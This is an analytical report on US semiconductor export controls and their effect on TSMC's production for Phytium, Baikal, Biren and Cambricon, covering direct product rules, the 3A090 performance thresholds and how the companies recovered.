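TSMC's reasons can only be inferred, but legal doubt is a likely one. Alchip needed months to get its lawyer's memo, and it was still asking BIS to classify the chips afterward. The classification mattered because the old direct product rule covered only items on the control list for national-security reasons. If TSMC had wrongly guessed that the rule didn't cover the chips, it would have shipped controlled goods to a listed company with military ties.

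TSMC could also have read the law correctly in April and still had wafers it couldn't sell in July. Wafers take months to make, and members of Congress were asking for the footnote that would make Phytium's chips subject to the EAR. In the Phytium listing, BIS exempted only goods already in transit on April 8. A similarly narrow exemption in a later rule would not have covered wafers still in the factory.

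But TSMC faced much the same risks in May 2019, when BIS put Huawei on the Entity List without a footnote, and it kept supplying Huawei for another year. One difference is that Huawei was a much larger customer. It bought about NT$167 billion of goods and services from TSMC in 2020. Phytium's entire business with Alchip that year, including Alchip's own fees and margin, came to about NT$2.8 billion, a sixtieth as much. In 2021 TSMC also had more orders than it could fill, so it could sell Phytium's wafers to someone else.

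The comparison doesn't show how much the money mattered, because other things had changed too. By 2021 TSMC had seen BIS extend the law to cover Huawei's chips, and a major American newspaper had just connected Phytium to missile research. The two cases do suggest that an ordinary listing is an unreliable way to cut off a foundry's important customer. Against a small customer, it may work about as well as a direct product rule as long as the foundry is cautious.

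Listing a chip designer does not bind its engineers. In early 2022 Shen told investors that Alchip had won three or four 5 nm processor projects in China, and that some of the people leading them came from Phytium. The new companies were aiming at markets that HiSilicon and Phytium had served (institutional buyers, data centers and PCs). On the same call, according to Alpha Spread's transcript, he said that more than 99% of Alchip's customers at 7 nm and below stayed with TSMC. Former Phytium engineers could thus hope to get chips from TSMC again by working for a company not on the list.

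### A direct product rule for a whole country

When Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022, the United States applied this form of the direct product rule to a country for the first time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022) created two such rules, one for Russia in general and one for Russian military end users.

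The general rule, as Baker McKenzie, a law firm, summarizes it, covers a foreign-made item going to Russia if both of these are true:

- The item is not "EAR99", the label for ordinary goods without a category of their own on the Commerce Control List.
- The item is the direct product of US-origin software or technology in Categories 3 to 9 of the list, which include electronics, computers and telecommunications, or it comes from a plant with a major component that is itself such a product.

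The first condition is the important change from Phytium's case. Phytium's chips had stayed outside American law because of their low classification, but under the Russia rule any category is enough to meet that condition.

The rule for military end users is even broader. The Washington think tank CNAS (2022) noted that it applied to 49 Russian entities and also covered items without their own category on the control list. CNAS called the new rules "the Huawei rule on steroids" because they covered an entire economy and many more products. In April 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the general rule to every category of the control list (*Expansion of Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus Under the Export Administration Regulations*).

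The table compares how the three regimes treat an ordinary processor that TSMC makes with American tools.

| | Phytium, April 2021 | Huawei, from August 2020 | Russia, from February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which customers | One listed company | Companies with footnote 1 | Anyone in Russia |
| Which products | Only those on the control list for national-security reasons | Any | Any with a category in the covered part of the control list; more for military end users |
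| Does TSMC need a license? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usual answer to an application | Does not arise | Presumption of denial, with exceptions below 5G | Policy of denial |

BIS excluded goods from countries that adopted similar controls, so those governments would make the licensing decisions for their companies. The Carnegie Endowment says that TSMC stopped supplying its Russian customers almost immediately after the invasion, and that Taiwan introduced formal limits in June 2022. These banned exports to Russia of chips that run faster than 25 MHz, have more than 144 pins or process data in units of 32 bits or more. PC processors passed the 25 MHz limit in the late 1980s, so almost no modern processor would be allowed. American law already required TSMC to stop, which it had not done in Phytium's case. The Taiwanese limits meant that a change in American policy would not be enough to restart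 production.

### The processors left in Taiwan

Russia had two main designers of general-purpose processors. Baikal Electronics sold the Baikal-M for workstations and the Baikal-T for telecommunications equipment, and MCST designed the Elbrus series. TSMC made chips for both. The United States, Britain and the European Union later sanctioned the two companies by name over their ties to Russia's defense ministry and arms industry, according to TrendForce.

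Baikal's chief executive, Andrey Evdokimov, says in www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022* (2025) that the company ordered more than 200,000 processors and had received about 60,000 by the spring of 2022. More than 150,000 others, some unfinished, were still in Taiwan in October 2025. He says Baikal cannot recover the chips or its money. The export rule restricts shipments, not refunds, but the later sanctions on Baikal may prevent a refund.

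Russia's minister of digital development, Maksut Shadayev, confirmed in December 2022 that manufacturers abroad had finished batches of both Baikal and Elbrus chips but had not delivered them. He said Russian companies built only 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems with Russian-designed processors that year, and would have built many more with the missing chips (Meduza's *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering Russian Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia* (2022)). All these figures come from press quotes by Russian officials and executives, who had a motive to blame sanctions for missed targets. There is little serious doubt that TSMC stopped deliveries, but the figure for the size of the undelivered orders comes only from Evdokimov.

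Baikal had planned to order 300,000 processors from TSMC by the end of 2022 and twice as many by 2025, beginning with its next product, a server chip called the Baikal-S. Gizchina's *Russian Company Cancels Production Of Baikal-S Processors Because Of TSMC's Refusal* reports that the company canceled the chip. The report is thinly sourced, but it fits with what Evdokimov said later.

### Looking for another manufacturer

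The most advanced factory in Russia could make chips at 90 nm, while MCST's best processors used TSMC's 16 nm process (Tom's Hardware's *Russia's CPU Substitution Plan Hits a Snag*). The gap is about five generations. To use a Russian plant, MCST would have to design a much simpler chip, and customers who found a way around the sanctions could already buy faster ones from abroad. Shadayev hoped that Russia would begin making processors by 2028.

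The rule also bound other foreign foundries, including SMIC in China, so they were little help. A foundry that ignored the rule would have risked losing its supply of American machines and parts for a customer that had ordered about 200,000 processors in total. Phytium, by comparison, delivered 1.5 million in 2020 alone.

TSMC had supplied Baikal's wafers and arranged their packaging, the last stage of manufacturing. After TSMC withdrew, about half of Baikal's chips were defective, according to TechSpot's *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate*. No Russian factory could have made the dies, so the fault probably lay in packaging, even though that is usually easier to move than wafer production.

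An industry manager quoted by Gizchina blamed the unreliable supply of Russian processors on problems with access to foreign intellectual property as well as to factories, and said that computer makers considered it too risky to design new machines around the processors. A designer can therefore lose its customers, and the revenue to pay for a redesign, while it is still looking for a foundry.

Three years after TSMC's last delivery, Huawei was selling high-end phones again, with chips made by SMIC. Baikal was still trying to recover the processors TSMC had made for it before the war more than three and a half years after the invasion. MCST's later position is less clear, but it too was limited to 90 nm at Russian fabs, and the same export rule restricted its access to foreign foundries.

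## Biren and the performance threshold, 2022 to 2023

The rules that cut off Huawei and Russia applied to particular buyers. In October 2022 the United States added a rule based on chip performance. A foundry that uses American tools needs a license to supply China with any processor above a set performance level, even if the customer is not on any restricted list.

Biren Technology, a Shanghai startup founded in 2019, became the test case. In August 2022 it presented its first AI processor, the BR100, which TSMC made on its 7 nm process. The company's slides for the Hot Chips engineering conference, *壁仞 BR100 GPGPU* (Hong and Xu, 2022), list 77 billion transistors and an average speed 2.6 times that of Nvidia's A100 across five AI workloads.

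### The two tests of October 2022

BIS announced the new controls on October 7, 2022. Its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gave the aim as restricting China's ability both to buy and to make high-end chips with military uses. The rule itself, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created a control category for advanced AI chips, 3A090. A chip belonged to it only if it reached both of these thresholds:

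- **Computing power:** trillions of operations per second (TOPS) × the bit length of each operation = 4,800 or more.
- **Transfer rate:** 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more to and from other chips, adding up all connections in both directions but leaving out those to the chip's working memory.

Multiplying by bit length puts chips that use different number formats on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If it supports several formats, the highest product counts. The transfer rate matters because developers train large AI models on many processors that have to exchange data constantly.

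The advanced computing direct product rule applied the category to foreign factories. It covers a foreign-made chip when all of these are true:

- The chip meets much the same condition on American technology as in the Huawei rule.
- The chip meets the 3A090 thresholds.
- The seller has "knowledge" that the chip is going to China, by itself or inside most kinds of equipment.

Nearly every advanced foundry meets the first condition, so in practice whether the rule applies depends on the chip's performance and destination. BIS would review most license applications under a presumption of denial. The rule took effect on October 21, two weeks after its release, and gave foundries no extra time for wafers still in production. In 2020, BIS had given Huawei's suppliers about 17 weeks.

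The rule also covered the design file, as the May 2020 Huawei rule had done with little effect on TSMC. Under the 2022 rule, a Chinese company needs a license to send the production data for a 3A090 chip out of China if it created the data with listed American software. A foundry that knowingly receives such a file without a license may not do anything further with it. TSMC therefore could not make the chip even for a buyer in Europe. BIS justified this by citing earlier cases in which chips designed by Chinese companies had supported China's military.

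To help companies find out whether an item was covered, BIS published a model certificate that a supplier could sign and pass along the supply chain. A designer could give one to its foundry, but the standard wording only confirmed that an item would be subject to the EAR if it went to China. A designer that wanted to certify that an item would not be subject to the EAR had to adapt the text. Thea Kendler, the BIS official in charge of export administration, told companies that the certificate did not replace their own checks on customers (Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*), so a foundry could not safely rely on a designer's signature.

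### TSMC stops before it decides

Biren concluded that its chips did not meet the criteria. According to Clarke's *TSMC stops work on Chinese AI chip amid sanctions confusion*, early press reports said that TSMC agreed. But within days, TSMC suspended production for Biren. Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022) cites one unnamed person, who said that TSMC had not yet decided whether the chips reached the threshold. The person linked the suspension to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100, which Nvidia could no longer sell in China. TSMC said only that it complied with all relevant rules, and the Commerce Department declined to discuss individual companies.

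Much of that public information came from Biren. On September 9, 2022, it announced that its smaller processor, the BR104, had beaten the A100 on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Peddie points out in *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* that the US government had ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 to China less than two weeks earlier. Benchmark results were not one of the rule's two tests, but the A100 was the best-known chip restricted by the rule, and Biren had publicly claimed that its own chips were faster.

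### How one link changed the result

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Chinese A800 GPU's Performance Revealed* lists the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia also advertises figures twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but the rule ignores those. Both formats give the same result:

312 × 16 = 624 × 8 = 4,992

The A100 is only 4% above the threshold for computing power. It also meets the threshold for transfer rate, according to *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, an article by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

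The BR100 is nowhere near the line. Biren's slides list 2,048 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 1,024 trillion at 16 bits:

2,048 × 8 = 1,024 × 16 = 16,384

This is 3.4 times the threshold, so Biren's case depended on the transfer rate. The slides advertise 2.3 terabytes per second of external bandwidth, but most of that is traffic with memory, which the rule leaves out. The specifications in Wccftech's *Birentech China Most Powerful GPU Biren BR100 Architecture Disclosed* separate the parts. Eight BLink connections, Biren's links between processors, carry 64 GB/s each, and a standard PCIe connection to the rest of the server carries 128 GB/s:

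8 × 64 + 128 = 640 GB/s

After the rule came out, Biren changed the specifications on its website from eight BLink connections to seven:

7 × 64 + 128 = 576 GB/s

By this count, 3A090 no longer covered the BR100, whose transfer rate had fallen by 10% while its computing power stayed the same.

Losing the link may not have mattered much to customers. Biren's slides describe servers with eight processors, each connected directly to the other seven. That takes seven links per processor and leaves the eighth for connections outside the server. But before the rule, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight, within servers and between them. Nvidia made a similar change for China with the A800, a version of the A100 with slower links.

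The BR104 needed no such change. It contains one of the BR100's two identical dies, which gives it a computing figure of 8,192 but only 384 GB/s of bandwidth over BLink and PCIe.

### Does the threshold apply to the die or the package?

These sums treat the finished package as the chip. But the two dies inside the BR100 package exchange data at 896 GB/s. If the rule applies to each die separately, this connection alone exceeds 600 GB/s, and removing a BLink makes no difference. The same reading could cover the BR104, whose die also has the connection, although it is inactive.

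SemiAnalysis complained that the rule was unclear about whether dies or packages counted, and about how to treat a part of the chip that the designer had switched off. The rule covers chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate, which seems to include chips with a link that software could turn back on. It is less clear whether the rule covers chips whose link is permanently disabled.

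A note in the rule requires companies to judge wafers, finished or unfinished, against the same thresholds as chips once the wafers' function is determined, though SemiAnalysis thought the rule gave no guidance on wafers. The note gives some support to the stricter reading. It was awkward for TSMC in particular, because a foundry delivers dies on wafers, and every die on Biren's wafers had the 896 GB/s connection.

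### What the foundry could check

TSMC knew more about the BR100 than almost anyone outside Biren. It had the layout, so it could count the eight BLink connections and measure the dies, and it did part of the packaging. But it could not tell from the layout whether Biren would permanently disable the eighth link in the products it sold. SemiAnalysis argued that the US government could not verify this either. Computing power also depends partly on configuration, because it rises with clock speed. Biren's published figures assumed 1 GHz, but the same silicon could run faster or slower.

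BIS had tried to avoid such questions by instructing companies, in a technical note, to assume the highest performance and transfer rate that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. This saves a foundry from testing a chip that does not exist yet, but it makes the chip's legal status depend on its designer's marketing. Biren had good reason to publish high numbers until October 2022 and a strong reason to publish lower ones afterward. The note does not cover a manufacturer that claims eight links in August and seven in October. TSMC could have treated the older figure as the highest claim or the newer one as a correction.

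The broad definition of knowledge made it risky for TSMC to accept the newer figure. TSMC had seen the eighth link in the layout, so investigators could later argue that it had ignored what it knew. It would break American law if it wrongly supplied Biren, but would lose only one startup's orders if it wrongly refused. TSMC had apparently made the same choice with Phytium the year before, when the doubt was mainly legal. This time it also had to worry about whether Biren's numbers were true.

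SemiAnalysis called the new specification an attempt to evade sanctions. That charge seems too strong if Biren did disable the link, because a company may lawfully design a product to fall below a published threshold, as Nvidia did. The charge would be fair if customers could restore the link, but the article contains no evidence that they could. SemiAnalysis also warned that Chinese packaging companies might take BR104 packages apart and rebuild the dies into BR100s, but it gave no example of this.

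### The formulas of October 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed the transfer-rate test a year later. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on October 17 and effective on November 17, the bureau explained that some chips outside the original category could train AI models almost as well as those inside it. It also agreed with companies that the old computing measure was ambiguous, because the industry had no consistent definition of "operations".

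The replacement, total processing performance (TPP), counts one type of operation, the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. This operation dominates AI workloads.

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

The 2 is there because data sheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. TPP is therefore normally the data-sheet TOPS multiplied by the bit length, and the results for the A100 and BR100 stay the same. The second new measure relates this figure to the size of the silicon:

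Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

The area includes all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, the type that foundries use at about 16 nm and below. BIS also split the category into two levels. A chip belongs to a level if it meets the conditions in any one of that level's rows:

| Level | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
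| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A seller could export data-center chips in the lower level, 3A090.b, to China without a license if it notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. Chips with a total processing performance below 4,800 were exempt from the category if the maker neither designed nor marketed them for data centers.

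Biren's slides put the BR100's area at 1,074 square millimeters, so its density is 16,384 ÷ 1,074, or about 15.3. The table compares the chips under the two rules, counting only connections outside the package for the 2022 transfer rate:

| | A100 | BR100, eight links | BR100, seven links | BR104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 computing measure | 4,992 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 2022 transfer rate, GB/s | 600 or more | 640 | 576 | 384 |
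| In 3A090 in 2022? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 2023 TPP | 4,992 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| 2023 performance density | Not needed | 15.3 | 15.3 | About 15.3 |
| Level in 2023 | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a | 3A090.a |

Removing links no longer helps, because neither formula includes them. Biren would have to reduce the BR100's computing power instead. A cut of about 71% would bring its TPP just below 4,800, but the chip would still fall under 3A090.b. Leaving the category entirely with the same dies would require a TPP below 2,400. That is a cut of more than 85%, and the chip would have less than half the computing power of the A100.

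Performance density also prevents a designer from avoiding the rule by dividing a large processor into smaller ones. If Biren cut the BR100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 4,096, below 4,800, and a customer could buy four times as many. But each would also have a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 15.3 and 3A090.a would still cover it. Biren would need to make at least 11 pieces to get each one below 1,600, the lowest TPP that the rule covers. Connecting that many small chips would be much harder than connecting a few large ones.

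The new formulas reduced the foundry's information problem but did not remove it. A foundry can measure die area itself, and it no longer has to work out which links will be active. But TPP still depends on the highest performance the manufacturer claims, and the exemption for chips outside data centers depends partly on how the manufacturer markets them. BIS added a warning sign to help foundries recognize restricted designs, and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted that the package also brought additional due diligence requirements. A later rule went further by presuming that chips from unapproved designers are restricted.

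BIS also extended the controls beyond China to exports to a wider group of countries, and to sales anywhere in the world to companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. A Chinese designer could no longer avoid the rule by having its chips delivered to a subsidiary in a country outside that wider group.

### Biren and Moore Threads on the Entity List

On the day it released the new formulas, BIS also added Biren and Moore Threads, a Beijing designer of graphics processors, to the Entity List. The two companies and their subsidiaries made up 13 entries. According to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Companies to Entity List* (2023), BIS said they were developing advanced chips that could provide AI capabilities for weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance.

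The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) required a license for all items subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial, and designated every entry under footnote 4. The direct product rule for footnote 4 companies, which BIS had already applied to Phytium, contains no performance threshold, so TSMC would now need a license to make even a slow chip for Biren. The exemption for chips outside data centers did not help Moore Threads, because it applied only to the 3A090 category.

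The listing took effect immediately, a month before the new formulas did. Foundries no longer had to judge the performance of Biren's chips. They only had to recognize Biren as the customer, which is simple when the designer places the order in its own name.

### Biren without TSMC

Losing its foundry left Biren in trouble well before the listing, even though it had a working design and had raised about $727 million to develop its processors. It cut its workforce by a third soon after TSMC stopped supplying it, according to TechPowerUp's *Chinese GPU Maker Biren Technology Loses its Co-Founder*, and its co-founder left only months after the company had presented the processors.

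The company survived and later went public. In November 2026, after BIS again tightened its rules for foundries and packaging companies, Biren said it had replaced the relevant components and services in its development and manufacturing with domestic or in-house ones. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* adds, citing the Chinese newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, that domestic suppliers now make and package Biren's chips.

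On November 25, Biren's shares fell to their lowest level since the company's stock market listing, then recovered slightly the next day. Shares in three other Chinese chip designers without factories, Moore Threads, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX, also fell after the rule was announced. An industry analyst told Yicai that the new rule could make it harder for such companies to predict production schedules, even when they have enough orders. Domestic manufacturing makes Biren less dependent on TSMC, but Yicai's report names no foundry and gives no production volumes, so it is unclear how many processors Biren can obtain.

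## Cambricon on the Entity List, 2022 to 2026

The United States put Cambricon Technologies, a Beijing designer of AI chips, on the Entity List in December 2022, after the company had been shipping processors in volume for about three years. Two months earlier, the new performance threshold had stopped TSMC's work for Biren. Cambricon's listing applied regardless of a chip's speed, so a foundry needed to know only who the customer was.

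Cambricon lost access to TSMC, shed more than a third of its research staff and kept losing money for two years. But in 2025 its revenue was almost nine times what it had been in the year of the listing, and it made its first annual profit.

### The listings of December 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* on December 15, 2022, and the rule took effect the next day. It added 36 organizations, all but one of them in China, and gave 21 of them a footnote 4 designation. Eleven of the 21 were Cambricon and its subsidiaries. The others included the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, where Cambricon began as a research project, and a research institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics.

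BIS listed all 21 on the grounds that they had acquired or tried to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernization, were major organizations in AI chips, and belonged to or had close ties with government bodies supporting the Chinese military and defense industry. It cited no particular purchase or weapon for Cambricon. The 15 organizations without the footnote, including the memory maker YMTC, received ordinary entries.

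An ordinary entry would have left TSMC free to ship Cambricon most chips, as it had with Phytium in 2021. Footnote 4 restricts those shipments through a direct product rule modeled on the August 2020 rule for Huawei. A foundry that depends on American equipment needs a license if it knows that a Footnote 4 company is a party to the transaction, or that the chip will go into something such a company makes, buys or orders.

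*Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022), a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, described the rule as covering foreign goods made with "substantial" American technology or tools. The legal test is stricter, because one essential machine is enough for the rule to apply. The table compares the two footnotes with the performance threshold, treating each rule separately.

| | Footnote 1 | Footnote 4 | Performance threshold of October 2022 |
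|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Huawei and its marked affiliates | Marked Chinese AI-chip and supercomputing organizations | Fast AI chips going to China |
| Slow chip for a marked company | License needed | License needed | No license needed |
| Fast AI chip for an unlisted Chinese company | No license needed | No license needed | License needed |
| What the foundry must find out | Who will buy or use the chip | Who will buy or use the chip | How fast the chip is and where it is going |
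| Usual answer to an application | Presumption of denial, with exceptions below 5G | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

A customer can try to get around a rule that targets it by name by ordering through someone else. BIS gave Cambricon's suppliers almost no time to adjust. Shipments already on their way on December 16 could continue, but wafers still in the factory were not exempt.

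### What TSMC made for Cambricon

In a filing made nine days before it was added to the Entity List, Cambricon (2022) reported that it had released four data center chips under the name Siyuan. It began volume shipments of the Siyuan 100 and 270 in 2019 and of the 290 in 2021. The 290 is for training AI models, while the 100, 270 and 370 are for inference, which means running trained models. The smaller Siyuan 220 went into cameras and other devices outside data centers.

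The Siyuan 290 and 370 are 7 nm designs. In *US adds 36 Chinese entities into Entity List, including YMTC*, Lin described Cambricon as a TSMC customer at 16 nm that had also developed a 7 nm chip, so the older Siyuan chips were probably 16 nm designs. Lin expected TSMC to stop dealing with Cambricon and thought no foundry outside China could take over the 7 nm work.

Pan-China's *Special Verification Opinion on Non-Capital Expenditure* (2022), an accountant's review from the same week as the chip filing, describes Cambricon's plan to go further and develop chips on a 5 nm process, with a budget of about 950 million yuan. In July 2020, analysts at a Chinese broker's Innovative Technology and Enterprise Services Research Center (2020) had already named the Entity List among the risks of buying Cambricon's shares.

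### What the company disclosed

Cambricon was seeking money from investors when BIS listed it, so the Shanghai Stock Exchange could demand explanations. In its February 2023 reply, Cambricon (2023) named its suppliers. It bought wafers mainly from TSMC of Taiwan, and design software and ready-made circuit blocks mainly from Cadence and Synopsys of the United States and Arm of Britain. It bought packaging mainly from ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States. Cambricon told the exchange that the listing had a limited effect on its research so far, but that changing suppliers would cost money in the long run and might hurt its results.

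By August 2023, Cambricon's chairman, Chen Tianshi, was saying publicly that supply problems had affected the company's products "to some extent". Yicai Global's translated article *Cambrian Chairman* (2023) reports that TSMC had suspended supply. The suspension delayed the first 7 nm chip from Cambricon's subsidiary for self-driving cars. The subsidiary reportedly laid off nearly half of its software department and kept only a few hardware employees.

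Cambricon's later filings disclose much less about its suppliers. The *2025 Annual Report* (2026) still warns that the listing puts the stability of the company's supply at risk, but it no longer names any foundry. It shows that one unidentified supplier received 4.2 billion yuan, or 55% of the company's purchases, and states that Cambricon left out some information because publishing it could harm the company or related parties. Before the listing, anyone could learn from Cambricon's own documents who made its chips, but outsiders now have to rely on press reports and inference, which makes the control harder to evaluate.

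### Two lean years and a surge

The table gives Cambricon's results in millions of yuan. The figures come from the company's filings, except the 2022 loss, which comes from *Cambricon's First Annual Profit*, by Yan.

| | Revenue | Net profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 721 | −825 |
| 2022 | 725–750 (company estimate) | −1,256 |
| 2023 | 709 | −848 |
| 2024 | 1,174 | −452 |
| 2025 | 6,497 | 2,059 |
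| January–September 2026 | 9,526 | 3,715 |

Cambricon's revenue fell by a third in the first half of 2023, to 114 million yuan, but most of this fall is not visible in the annual figures, which show a drop of at most 5%. The company usually earned most of its revenue late in the year, when it delivered computing clusters to city governments. These clusters provided nearly two-thirds of its revenue in 2022, almost none of it in the first nine months.

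Cambricon's revenue reached its low point in 2024. Huatai Securities' *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026) puts revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 1,890 million yuan, 91% more than a year earlier. Revenue in the fourth quarter of 2024 must therefore have been about 990 million, which leaves only about 185 million for the first nine months of that year. The surge began in the fourth quarter of 2024, nearly two years after the listing, and this time revenue did not drop after New Year. It was 1,111 million yuan in the first quarter of 2025 and had reached 3,531 million by the third quarter of 2026.

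Some of the early weakness had causes other than the listing. Cambricon had lost money every year since 2017. Its revenue from chips for devices fell almost 80% in 2022, before the listing could have had any effect, because one large customer's needs changed and the Siyuan 220 was near the end of its life.

Cambricon's research and development staff fell from 1,207 in mid-2022 to 980 a year later and 741 at the end of 2024, then rose to 887 by the end of 2025. Research and development spending, excluding share-based pay, changed much less, staying between 1.07 and 1.17 billion yuan a year from 2023 to 2025.

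Cambricon could afford to wait for another manufacturer because investors kept funding it. According to its *Special Report on the Use of Raised Funds in 2025* (2026), the company raised 1.67 billion yuan in April 2023 by selling new shares at 121 yuan each. In 2025 it raised another 3.99 billion yuan at 1,195 yuan a share. Baikal in Russia had no comparable source of money after it lost access to TSMC, and Biren was still a private startup.

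### Why sales recovered

Demand alone cannot explain the timing of Cambricon's sales recovery. Chinese interest in AI chips was already strong in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and Cambricon's share price nearly tripled in the first eight months of that year. Yet its sales fell, and its chairman complained about supply. The most likely change before the end of 2024 is that Cambricon found a foundry in China.

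TrendForce, citing the magazine Business Today, reports that Cambricon's Siyuan 590, launched in 2023, is made on a domestic 7 nm process and delivers about 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100. This evidence is secondhand, but it fits the production figures. Cambricon made 127,673 chips and cards in 2025, about five times the roughly 25,000 it made in 2024. It sold about 39,000 in 2024, so it met part of that year's demand from stock.

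Footnote 4 also applies to foundries in China, as the Huawei rule did. If SMIC, the obvious candidate at 7 nm, is making Cambricon's chips without a license, the rule has failed to stop the foundry that is hardest for BIS to supervise. Cambricon does not address this in its filings. New software and long testing by large customers could also explain part of the delay, since Cambricon credits its growth to better products and says they passed demanding customer trials.

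Once Cambricon had chips to sell, American limits on Nvidia, its main competitor, helped it sell them. The October 2023 formulas covered Nvidia's A800 as well as the A100. TrendForce says in *China GPU Race Intensifies* that the tightening limits on Nvidia created unprecedented growth opportunities for Chinese designers. In February 2026, Huatai Research (2026), part of a Chinese broker with a "buy" rating on Cambricon, expected uncertainty over exports of Nvidia's H200 to push Chinese cloud companies toward domestic chips. It also considered Cambricon better than its rivals at securing supply.

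Other Chinese designers were also growing, which suggests a shared cause. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue rose by 58% at Hygon and by an estimated 106% to 151% at MetaX, according to China Securities Journal's *Domestic AI Chip Leader's Results Up 147%* (2026). Cambricon's 107% is in the same range. The industry analyst Peddie (2026) points to the home market in *Cambricon doubles revenue on domestic AI demand*. Cambricon makes nearly all its sales there. Its 2025 sales outside mainland China came to 67,000 yuan, roughly the price of one of its data-center products.

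The state's role is harder to measure. City computing centers were Cambricon's main customers in 2021 and 2022 and probably kept the business going. They cannot have driven the surge in revenue, because data-center chips, cards and servers made up 99.7% of revenue in 2025, and the clusters those centers bought no longer appear as a separate product line. Government grants of 263 million yuan equaled about an eighth of that year's profit. But state-owned companies can also buy ordinary cards, and Cambricon lists telecom operators and banks among its main markets. A state-owned shareholder owns 15.6% of the company.

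Internet companies probably bought the most from Cambricon. Huatai Securities attributes the growth in late 2025 to steady shipments to them. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is named most often, but Cambricon does not identify its customers. Its annual report shows that five customers provided 89% of revenue in 2025, the largest spent 1.7 billion yuan, and four of the five were new that year. A few large orders can therefore account for nearly all the growth, and losing one or two customers could reverse much of it.

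### Did the control fail?

There is a good case that the listing failed. BIS listed Cambricon because it considered a Chinese AI-chip company with government ties a risk to national security. Four years later, the company is much larger, profitable and developing new processors. It spent 1.23 billion yuan on research and development in the first nine months of 2026, 45% more than a year earlier, according to its *2026 Third Quarter Report* (2026). Its most important new supplier is probably a Chinese foundry, over which Washington has less influence than it had over TSMC.

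Revenue is a poor measure of computing power, though, because it depends on prices, and Cambricon sells in a market where the strongest competitor cannot offer its best products. Cambricon's chips suggest that the listing did real damage. In 2022 the company was planning a 5 nm product. The Siyuan 590 is reportedly still at 7 nm, and it is slower than Nvidia's A100, which was introduced three years earlier. Cambricon also had very little to sell for almost two years, just as demand for AI chips was growing rapidly.

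Cambricon's accounts do not show whether domestic manufacturing costs more. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, was 57% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. A low share of working dies would raise its costs, but customers with few alternatives may be covering those costs by paying higher prices.

The balance sheet shows another kind of cost:

| Millions of yuan | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | September 2026 |
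|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 1,774 | 4,944 | 11,665 |
| Notes payable, mostly owed for supplies | 0 | 351 | 4,966 |

Prepayments to suppliers also quadrupled in the first nine months of 2026, to 3,044 million yuan. The number of finished chips and cards in stock barely changed in 2025, so the inventory growth that year was in materials, as the company says. If its margin is still about 55%, the September inventory would cover more than seven quarters of sales at the latest rate. China Securities Journal interprets the figures as an effort to lock in suppliers' capacity. Huawei similarly ordered ahead before it lost access to TSMC. Cambricon may just be preparing for rapid growth, but it would have less reason to hold so much inventory if it trusted its supply.

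It is also unclear how much of the damage came from the listing itself. Without it, TSMC could have continued to make Cambricon's slower chips. But from November 2023, the performance rules would have stopped TSMC from making a Cambricon processor that could match the A100. Because of the listing, Cambricon lost its existing products and about a year in which it might have found a way to stay under the first threshold, as Biren tried to. Over a longer period, the listing hurt Cambricon by taking away its foundry, but the limits on Nvidia helped it by giving it customers who would probably have preferred Nvidia's chips.

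On balance, Cambricon's recovery looks more like a change of manufacturer after a costly delay than an escape from the control. TSMC stopped supplying the company, and the replacement process is well behind what TSMC offers its other customers. But because the control works by delay, it loses value as the replacement improves, and Cambricon expects it to improve. Zheng (2026) reports in *Cambricon's Revenue and Net Profit Both Double in First Three Quarters* that the company is targeting total revenue of at least 100 billion yuan for 2026 to 2028. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, Cambricon will need to average more than 43 billion yuan a year in 2027 and 2028, over three times its 2026 revenue. At current prices, its suppliers would have to deliver more than three times as many chips a year.

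## Sophgo and the TSMC dies found in Huawei's AI processors

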